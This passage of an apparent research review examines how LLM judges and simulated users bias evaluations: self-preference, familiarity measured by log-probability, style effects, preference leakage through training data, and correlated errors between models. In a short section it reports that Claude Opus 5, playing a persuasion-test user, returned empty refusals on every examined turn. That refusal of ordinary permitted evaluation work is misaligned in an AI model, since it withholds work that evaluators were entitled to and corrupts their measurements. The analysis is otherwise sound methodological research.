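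Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own selection with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally, and showed each with a true or a false label. Labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, while its true source changed the score by only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six both raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "another". In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by a smaller amount, 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered the scores for feasibility.

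These results show that a belief about authorship is enough to change a score, but not that judges form such a belief when nobody tells them the author, as is normal in a benchmark. A judge may still learn the author from the transcript if the assistant mentions its own name.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make unlabelled text harder to recognise. Their judges compared their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with those of other models. When the judge was wrong and the other model was right, recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63. Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This lowered recognition, and the judges chose the correct answer more often. Human annotators saw no difference in quality, and the same edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models'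 answers.

However, changes in preference do not track changes in recognition very well. Of four additional judges, Mistral Small improved the most on these cases, from 26.8% to 33.5% correct, but it identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% after. In a programming test, a separate model restyled the judge's code without changing what it did. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solution over its own faulty one 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. The percentages suggest this test had only about 22 cases, but the result is hard to explain by recognition alone.

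Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more lenient towards their own failed outputs when they identified those outputs as theirs. On LiveCodeBench, judges passed these failures 1.88 times as often as the failures of unrelated models. But a judge may identify code as its own because it has already wrongly judged the code correct, in which case recognition would not explain the leniency.

Recognition also explains self-preference better than it explains family preference. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues graded its own output, so recognition could produce a family preference there only if judges mistook a related model's answers for their own or recognised the family as a whole. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from GPT-3.5's about as easily as from Llama 2's. If models easily mistook a related model's text for their own, GPT-4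 should have had more difficulty with GPT-3.5's summaries.

### Does the judge find the text familiar?

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. It can also calculate the probability it would have given to each token of a text that it did not write. For an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, written in reply to prompt $x$, judge $j$'s mean log-probability per token is

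$$\ell_j(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_j(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The value is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text is to the judge. Many studies instead use perplexity, $e^{-\ell_j(y)}$, which is low for predictable text.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed that judges favour their own output because it is familiar to them. It found that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than human evaluators did, whether or not the judges had written it. This explanation extends to model families, because a judge can find a related model's text predictable without recognising its source.

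Awuni and colleagues measured the difference in predictability. The judge assigned a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token to answers from its own family and −1.38 to answers from other families. These correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 0.50 ($e^{-0.69}$) and 0.25 ($e^{-1.38}$).

They then added the difference in log-probability between the two competing answers to a regression that already controlled for the candidates' strength, length and similarity of style. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This means that belonging to the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.12, down from about 1.35.

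Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of family preference. That would be a claim about mediation, meaning that the shared family makes the text predictable and the predictability then raises the score, but a common cause could produce the same numbers. Suppose that training taught every Qwen model to answer first and then list its reasons. A Qwen judge would find such an answer predictable and would also give it a high score, but it might score the answer just as highly if it were unpredictable. Another possible explanation is that predictable text is better.

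The coefficients 0.299 and 0.116 are not strictly comparable, because adding a variable to this type of regression can change the scale of the other coefficients. The log-probabilities also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer, so the remaining 0.116 may include familiarity that the measurement missed. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

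Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps come close to such a test. They chose the method because small edits tend to change a model's probabilities more for its own text than for other text. Their result therefore supports familiarity at least as much as recognition.

Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs that a judge found most predictable, it still passed its own failed outputs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 times as often on HealthBench. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the bias on the health questions, but not on the code. The comparison is fairly coarse, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter.

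Chae and colleagues argue that their experiment counts against familiarity as an explanation, since the judges didn't favour their own selections even though each model had characteristic choices. But the judges all read the same 200 ready-made sentences, so the text was no more predictable to the model that had selected it. Only the combination of sentences could be familiar, which is a much weaker signal than a model's own phrasing.

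Recognition and familiarity may not be fully separate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal activity along a direction linked to its uncertainty about the next token strongly changed how likely the model was to claim a text as its own. However, most of the effect came from parts of the prompt outside the text, and without the alteration, activity along that direction predicted recognition only weakly. The experiment therefore does not show that models identify their own text by how predictable it is.

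### Is it a matter of style?

Models from one family often share habits such as using bulleted lists, hedging claims or ending with an offer of more help. If judges prefer answers with their own family's habits, rewriting all answers in one style should remove the preference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in either an attractive or a humorous style. The attractive style reduced the gap between the judge's verdicts and the reference panel's from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The humorous style had a smaller effect on the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the gap from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

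Style therefore seems to matter, but some of the preference remains without it. The experiment also can't separate style from familiarity, because DeepSeek's rewrites are less predictable to the judge that wrote the originals. The rewriting may also hide real differences between the answers, which would make all judges less decisive.

Mahbub and Feng tried the reverse and had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall, but both recognition and self-preference rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the differences in style were gone. Rewriting cannot remove this form of favouritism, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct.

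They then tested style against content by pairing the other model's correct answers with explanations written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answers with explanations written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answers they had previously rejected, while weaker judges became less likely to. A strong judge can therefore favour a familiar explanation even when it disagrees with the conclusion.

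Length is the easiest stylistic habit to measure. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on HealthBench and LiveCodeBench was stronger for longer outputs, perhaps because they are harder to check. In Awuni and colleagues' regression, however, controlling for length did not reduce the family coefficient, so a shared preference for long answers is unlikely to explain their result.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the judge's overall style. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. This similarity did not predict which answer the judge preferred (p = 0.91). The result does not rule out the style explanation because, as Awuni and colleagues point out, embeddings capture broad similarities of meaning and style but not specific habits such as formatting, lists or hedging. Two answers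 with the same content could have nearly the same embedding even if one is a numbered list and the other is a single paragraph.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to correct for bias. The method compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same question, and a small neural network then adjusts the result. Before the correction, judges' scores for themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. But the network is trained to move every judge's scores towards the consensus, so the narrower range doesn't show that similarity to the judge's answer caused the bias.

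### Can training data pass a preference on?

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a model from another family that was trained on the judge's own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used versions without instruction training because that training might already have included text from other models. The fine-tuned models then competed in pairs on two sets of questions, judged by the models that had written the training answers.

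Let $w_i$ be the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher, and $v_i$ the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. For two students, the preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_1 - v_1}{w_1 + v_1} + \frac{w_2 - v_2}{w_2 + v_2}\right)$$

The score compares different judges on the same candidate, as the column comparison by Awuni and colleagues does. If each student won 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score would be 24%, but that wouldn't mean that a judge adds 24 points to its student's result.

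Li and colleagues then kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the original sources of the training text and varied how closely the judges were related to those two models. All the students in this comparison were Mistral models.

| Relation of the judges to the teachers | First question set (Arena-Hard) | Second question set (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
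| Text passed on through another Mistral model, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Text passed on through another Mistral model, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two rows with an extra Mistral model, Li and colleagues first trained one Mistral model on the judge's answers, then trained a new student on that model's answers. The judge's preference for this student was almost as strong as for a student trained directly on the judge's answers.

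The score for a different series may also be low because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. A judge with inconsistent verdicts gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score even if its preferences are the same. All the figures in the table depend on a single pair of teachers.

The score depended heavily on how the students learned from the teachers. It was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, 5.2% when the students learned only from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they were not trained and only saw a few of the teachers' answers in the prompt. When Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with other training data, the score rose with the share of teachers' answers, and they found no safe threshold.

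Recognition is unlikely to explain these results. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, none did clearly better than chance. The teachers had left detectable traces in the answers, though, since a small classifier trained to match each answer to one of three teachers was right 82.4% of the time.

Some of these traces are stylistic. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model remove one kind of feature at a time from the answers. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style features such as tone and sentence rhythm lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The effects were smaller for the students of Llama and Gemini. Removing style or formatting lowered their score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the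 wording hardly affected it. Training data therefore passes on a preference partly through style, but apparently in other ways too.

Training on the same data can also make two families more alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of conversations and found self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points. Self-preference was 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately.

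### A brand name is an imperfect guide

In experiments by Li and colleagues, judges favoured Mistral models that had learned indirectly from the judges' own text. This preference was stronger than the one GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed for models trained on the output of other models in their families. Choosing an assistant and a judge from different developers therefore offers little protection against this bias if one of them was trained on the other's output.

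Models from different developers may also favour similar text, for reasons that nobody can trace. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the leakage score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The other two pairings, which both included Gemini 1.5 Flash, had scores from 16.4% to 27.9%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences and Gemini's differ from theirs.

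Public leaderboards provide some evidence of the problem, though it is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. AlpacaEval ranked the judge one place higher than LMArena did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues class as students of GPT-4, an average of 1.33 places higher. A comparison of four models can't rule out other differences between the leaderboards as the cause. A check for shared brand names would not have linked the Vicuna models to GPT-4.

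A more direct check uses log-probabilities. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each candidate's answers are to each judge, and treating a large gap as a warning. This would also flag an unrelated model that had picked up the judge's phrasing. It requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to text it didn't generate, which are easy to obtain for open-weight models but often unavailable for closed ones.

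## Does an assistant do better with a simulated user from its own family?

Unlike a judge, a simulated user shapes the conversation. If it comes from the assistant's own family, it might phrase requests in a way the assistant handles well, reveal each fact when the assistant is likely to ask for it, and accept answers in the form the assistant tends to give. The hypothesis is that the assistant succeeds more often with this user than with an unrelated one that is just as easy to serve.

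Some simulated users are easier for every assistant, for example because they state the whole request clearly at the start. The decomposition that Awuni and colleagues use for judges can separate this from a family effect. For assistant $a$ and simulated user $u$, the success rate is

$$Y_{au} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_u + \gamma_{au}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_a$ is how capable the assistant is, $\beta_u$ is how easy the simulated user is to serve, and $\gamma_{au}$ is what remains for this particular pair. The hypothesis predicts a positive $\gamma_{au}$ when both models come from one family.

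### Why one assistant is not enough

*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri and colleagues, paired a GPT-4o assistant with four different simulated customers and kept everything else the same. The assistant did better with two of the three unrelated models than with GPT-4o as the customer. Its success rate was 67.8% with GPT-4o and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest of the four.

That does not rule out an own-family effect. The assistant's capability is the same in all four scores, but every difference between them combines $\beta_u$ and $\gamma_{au}$. GPT-4o may be a difficult simulated user for any assistant, and a good fit between GPT-4o as user and GPT-4o as assistant may have offset part of the resulting drop in score.

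A second assistant would separate the two. With one assistant and one simulated user from each of two families, $A$ and $B$, the contrast is

$$D = (Y_{AA} + Y_{BB}) - (Y_{AB} + Y_{BA})$$

Each assistant and each simulated user appears once on each side of the minus sign, so their separate effects cancel, and $D/2$ is the average advantage of a matched pair. Suppose a Claude assistant succeeded on 70% of the tasks with GPT-4o as the customer and 85% with Sonnet 4.5. Then $D$ would be (67.8 + 85) − (75.9 + 70) = 6.9, an average advantage of about 3.5 points for matched pairs, even though GPT-4o did worse with itself as the customer than with Sonnet 4.5. If the Claude assistant succeeded on only 75% with Sonnet 4.5, $D$ would be −3.1.

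Contamination could still make $D$ misleading. If Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the benchmark's tasks and this helps every assistant equally, the benefit cancels out of $D$. But a Claude assistant may have been trained on the same tasks, and any extra gain from pairing the two would look like a family effect.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a newer assistant. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with human users. With three frontier models as the customer (GPT-5.5 itself, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4%, so its rate with itself was within two points of its rate with either of the others. With two small off-the-shelf Qwen models as the customer, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. This is again a single assistant, so differences in $\beta_u$ could mask a family effect.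 Still, all three frontier models raised the score by about 20 points over human users, far more than they differed from each other.

Seshadri and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o's scores as the assistant varied least between runs when GPT-4o simulated the customer too. The standard deviation was 1.2 points, against 1.9 to 3.5 with the other simulated customers. They suggest that closer alignment between the two models may make results more stable, but three runs are too few to establish this. If two customers produce equally variable scores and the scores are normally distributed, the ratio of their variances over three runs each exceeds $f$ with probability $1/(1+f)$. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o the ratio is $(3.3/1.2)^2 \approx 7.6$, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 23% of the time. GPT-4o might also be a consistent customer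 for any assistant. Stable scores can also be wrong, since two models may repeat the same misunderstanding in every run.

### Partners matched by training

An assistant can also adapt to a simulated user by training with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small Qwen2.5 assistant, each with a different simulated user built from a larger Qwen2.5 model. They prompted some of the simulated users to play a person and fine-tuned another on messages that people had written in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A Qwen3 judge and a Mistral judge supplied the reward, so Qwen models served as the assistant, the simulated users and one of the two judges.

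The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user earned higher rewards with that user, but people saw no improvement. In a study with 283 participants, it won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. Assistants trained with prompted users also did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned user, but the one trained with the fine-tuned user did well with prompted users.

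An assistant can therefore adapt to one kind of simulated user and score higher without getting better with real people. Lineage cannot explain the difference here, because every assistant and simulated user was a Qwen2.5 model. But if a developer trains its assistant with simulated users from the same family, even a crossed design will not separate the effect of shared lineage from the effect of that training.

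Phan and colleagues' results roughly test whether practice with one model carries over to its relatives. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS-9B, a simulated user they had built from a Qwen model and human conversations. They then tested both copies with nine other simulated users in eight environments. If practice with GPT-5.5 helped with GPT models in general, the copy trained with it should have compared better with the other copy when the user was GPT-5.6 than when it was one of the other eight. Instead, it trailed by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6 and by an average of 3.3 points with the others. The scores have no error margins, so the one-point difference between these gaps is not evidence of a family penalty, but the results show no sign of a family advantage either.

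The advantage of a familiar simulated user can also reverse with more training. In an exploratory test in *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either the 20-billion or the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss as the user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the version it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, each did better with the other version.

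Their main experiments measure how much the assistant's success depends on receiving the user's facts. They kept the simulated user unchanged but randomly replaced sentences in its replies with a note that the sentence was inaudible. When each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced, the success rate of a Qwen agent on τ²-bench fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. This 12.7-point drop is larger than the full range across Seshadri and colleagues' four customers. Training the agent under the same conditions did not help; its success rate was then 39.2%. A simulated user from a family that reveals facts more fully could therefore raise scores a good deal, but it would do so for any assistant, so the effect belongs to $\beta_u$.

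A simulated user can also be fitted to a particular assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulated user trained on conversations with one assistant may respond wrongly to another. The problem arises when developers label each finished conversation, for example as ending in a purchase, and train the simulated user to produce messages that fit the label. Suppose 80% of people buy one item when it is recommended, 20% buy another, and the old assistant recommended each half the time. Half of the conversations then end in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first item should raise that to 80%, but if the evaluators draw labels in the old proportions, the simulation still gives 50%.

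They observed a related failure with shopping assistants. When talking to an unfamiliar, very terse assistant, a simulated user trained in this way wrote 25.4 words per turn, compared with 11.7 for people, and expressed negative sentiment more than twice as often. This makes "family" harder to define for simulated users. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model, but it learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

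### When a matched pair sets the difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people, using a difficulty scale that came from GPT-4o talking to itself. They ran that pair five times and sorted the retail tasks into six levels, from no successes to five. They picked three tasks from each level, and participants in four countries then attempted a selection of these 18 tasks with the GPT-4o assistant. The measure of mismatch is

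$$E = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

where $h_i$ is the success rate with human users at level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with the simulated customer, and $w_i$ is the level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States, $E$ was 15.1 points. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

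Part of this mismatch is regression to the mean, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to obtain $s_i$. A task that failed all five times may have a true success rate of 15% and have failed each time by chance. In new runs with the same customer, the average for the lowest level would probably rise above zero.

The size of this effect depends on how the true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$, which is 14.3% at the 0% level and 57.1% at the 60% level. With the same number of conversations at each level, $E$ would then be about 8.6 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer. The effect is smaller if the true rates cluster near 0 and 100%. Under one common assumption of that kind, the expected rate is $(k+0.5)/6$ and $E$ is 5.0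 points.

Regression can explain roughly 8 to 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only 2 or 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level. The 21-point gap is therefore better evidence that people and the simulated customer differ, though it is based on three tasks. Phan and colleagues report a mismatch of 8.1 points among human users in a similar τ-bench comparison, so an $E$ of zero is not a realistic target.

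A follow-up experiment has the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, repeated the five runs and found that 11 of the 18 tasks had changed level. They conclude that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but under either assumption about the true rates, 10 or 11 tasks would be expected to change level even with an identical prompt.

Sorting the tasks with one batch of runs and scoring them with another would remove the regression, but not the influence of using GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. If GPT-4o misunderstands certain tasks in the same way in both roles, those tasks will end up at the lowest level, and people will appear to do surprisingly well on them. Running the same 18 tasks with a simulated customer from another model family would help show whether this happened.

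### How simulated users write

Simulated users from different families have much in common, because most of them are assistant models playing the role of a user. Suh and colleagues describe their messages as overly cooperative and well structured. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, 39.2% of the simulated customer's turns contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of people's turns. The simulated customer also asked questions more often, in 18.8% of turns compared with 9.8% for people. Its messages were nearly the same length as people's.

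Phan and colleagues also tested simulated users on RealUserSim, a benchmark of 600 WildChat conversations. They measured how often a simulated user matched the real person in three respects.

| Simulated user | Language style | Flow of information | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.6% | 52.2% | 40.3% |
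| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.8% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| MIMESIS-9B | 89.5% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

All four general-purpose models matched people's personas more often than they matched how people released information. For example, the instructions for one τ-bench task describe a private person who avoids sharing details and wants a cheaper desk lamp. When the assistant asked for identification, the human participant first asked why it needed a name and postcode. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both without asking why. MIMESIS-9B was too guarded, refusing to identify itself and eventually asking for a transfer.

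Simulated users can also accept answers less readily than people. In another example, an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas, but the corrected sentences had none. The real user thanked it and moved on, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all pointed out the inconsistency when they played that user. They behaved like assistants checking someone's work, which could make a conversation harder for the assistant under test.

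Phan and colleagues used the method of the human study *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (2026) to score how closely simulated customers' reactions to the assistant's mistakes resembled people's. GPT-5.5 scored 82.8 out of 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.4 and Claude Opus 5 60.5. Yet the GPT-5.5 assistant's success rates with the three simulated customers were within two points of each other. The habits these models share may affect the assistant's success rate more than their differences do, in which case an assistant would benefit from talking to almost any frontier model, whether or not it belongs to the same family.

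The way simulated users write only partly explains why they are easier to serve. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated customer. People misread the task or carried out only part of it, which lowers the success rate however they phrase their messages.

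### When a model refuses the role

A simulated user can also change a test by refusing to take part. In PersuadeGym, one of the environments in Phan and colleagues' study, the simulated user holds an opinion and the assistant earns points by changing it. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, it returned an empty refusal on all 672 turns that they examined. The software replaced each refusal with a stock line about having trouble understanding the argument and left the opinion unchanged, so all five versions of the assistant scored zero regardless of what they argued.

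This was not a trait of the Claude family, because Claude Sonnet 5 moved from "Neutral" to "Partly Agree" on the same input. The untrained assistant scored 54.8 with Sonnet 5 as the user, close to its 57.5 with GPT-5.6, but only 12.3 with Kimi K3. Its scores with the two Claude models therefore differed much more than its scores with Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6.

Refusals by the simulated user that affect every assistant equally lower $\beta_u$ and leave the ranking unchanged. If a simulated user refused only some assistants, perhaps because of how they worded a sensitive argument, the resulting zero scores would enter $\gamma_{au}$ and could be mistaken for a family effect. Evaluators can avoid this by recording refusals separately from failed conversations.

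### When the simulated user and the judge are related

A judge may also favour a simulated user from its own family. Tennenholtz and colleagues checked for this after finding that simulated users seemed to fit their personas better than real people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a description of each real user from their conversations. A model then played a user with that description, and a Gemini judge rated from 0 to 1 how well the real and simulated users' messages fitted it.

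For descriptions of a persona and a goal, the simulated users scored 0.96 and the real people behind the descriptions scored 0.89. For cognitive profiles, which cover traits such as familiarity with the system, the scores were 0.90 and 0.72. The order reversed for summaries of the whole conversation, where the simulated users scored 0.85 and people scored 0.92, so the Gemini judge did not always rate simulated text higher.

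Tennenholtz and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 judge the cognitive profiles. It gave the simulated users 0.86 and people 0.58, a gap of 0.28, compared with 0.18 under the Gemini judge. If the Gemini judge's preference for its own family had caused the gap, a judge from another family should have narrowed it. Because only the judge changed, this result is easier to interpret than that of *Claw-Eval*, which replaced the simulated user and the judge together.

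Swapping the judges doesn't rule out a preference that both share. Gemini and GPT-5.6 may both rate model-written text as a better fit than human writing, and any judge can easily match a simulated user to its description when the user echoes the description's wording. Settling this would require human raters. The scores also don't show whether a related judge would grade the assistant higher, because they measure how well the user's messages fit a description.

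Tennenholtz and colleagues interpret the high scores as over-compliance, meaning that the simulated users follow their descriptions too rigidly to behave like real people. Conversation length, which can be measured without a judge, supports this interpretation. Simulated users prompted with a cognitive profile averaged 6.45 turns, compared with 4.31 in the real conversations. Those prompted with a summary of the whole conversation averaged 8.62, which gives an assistant twice as many turns to get the answer right as a real user would.

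## What errors can all three roles miss together?

A judge with no bias towards its own model family can still pass a mistake because it would have made the same one. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. If the simulated user and the judge come from the assistant's family, training may have given all three the same false information. The simulated user then thanks the assistant, and the judge gives full marks.

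*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a related failure in which judges often made exactly the same mistake as the answer they were grading, even when the prompt told them to solve the problem themselves first. The paper proposed having the judge write its solution before seeing the answer, then use that solution as a reference. This helps when the judge would otherwise copy a mistake from the answer, but not when it would make the same mistake on its own.

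### The chance of an unnoticed failure

An assistant's error goes unnoticed if the simulated user does not expose it and the judge then misses it:

$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = P(\text{assistant errs}) \times P(\text{user does not expose it} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{judge misses it} \mid \text{both})$$

Suppose the assistant errs in 10% of conversations, the simulated user normally fails to expose 40% of those errors, and the judge normally misses 30% of the unexposed ones. Then 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2% of conversations contain an unnoticed error. But the assistant makes the kinds of errors its model family tends to make, and shared training may make the other two roles miss those errors more often. If the user fails to expose 80% of them and the judge misses 70% of those, the share of conversations with an unnoticed error rises to 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6%.

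These figures are invented to show how two moderate increases multiply. The increases also lower the reported failure rate. If every noticed error counts as a failure and the judge raises no false alarms, that rate is 8.8% in the first case and 4.4% in the second, although the assistant fails in 10% of conversations in both cases.

The rate at which the simulated user misses errors is the hardest to guess. Simulated users can be better than people at exposing errors, as in Phan and colleagues' missing commas example. Most research on shared errors covers models that answer questions or grade answers, so it is more useful for estimating the judge's rate than the user's.

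### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore correct for chance. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

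$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \text{mean}\!\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

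where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options. If both averages are 0.7 and every question has four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. Independent models would score zero. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, which simpler measures of shared error ignore.

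Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The 8,707 hard questions also existed in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure similarity between models. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

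Goel and colleagues use the term "affinity bias" for a judge giving higher scores to models similar to itself, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors would produce the same pattern without any preference. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it passes wrong answers that match them and fails correct ones that don't. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation.

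*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. Similar training may not explain all of the excess, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to people as well as models. Whatever the cause, a judge that shares the assistant's error is likely to mark the wrong answer correct.

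Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The resulting score is off by

$$\text{judged} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{assistant right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose that out of 100 questions the assistant gets 30 wrong, the judge gets 20 wrong, and both miss 15 of the same ones. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, a judge that grades against its own answers passes nine wrong answers and fails five correct ones, so the assistant scores 74 instead of 70. On HELM, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

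In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis accounted for how permissive each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

### Why changing vendor is only a partial remedy

In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points. Models of average accuracy from different companies already agreed about 27 points more often than chance, so changing company would remove about 8% of the excess agreement. Family mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture another 7.6, so changing both would remove roughly a third of the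 excess.

On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company on how often models agreed on wrong answers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and also found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

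Newer judges' errors are also strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). With three Gemini judges added, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family.

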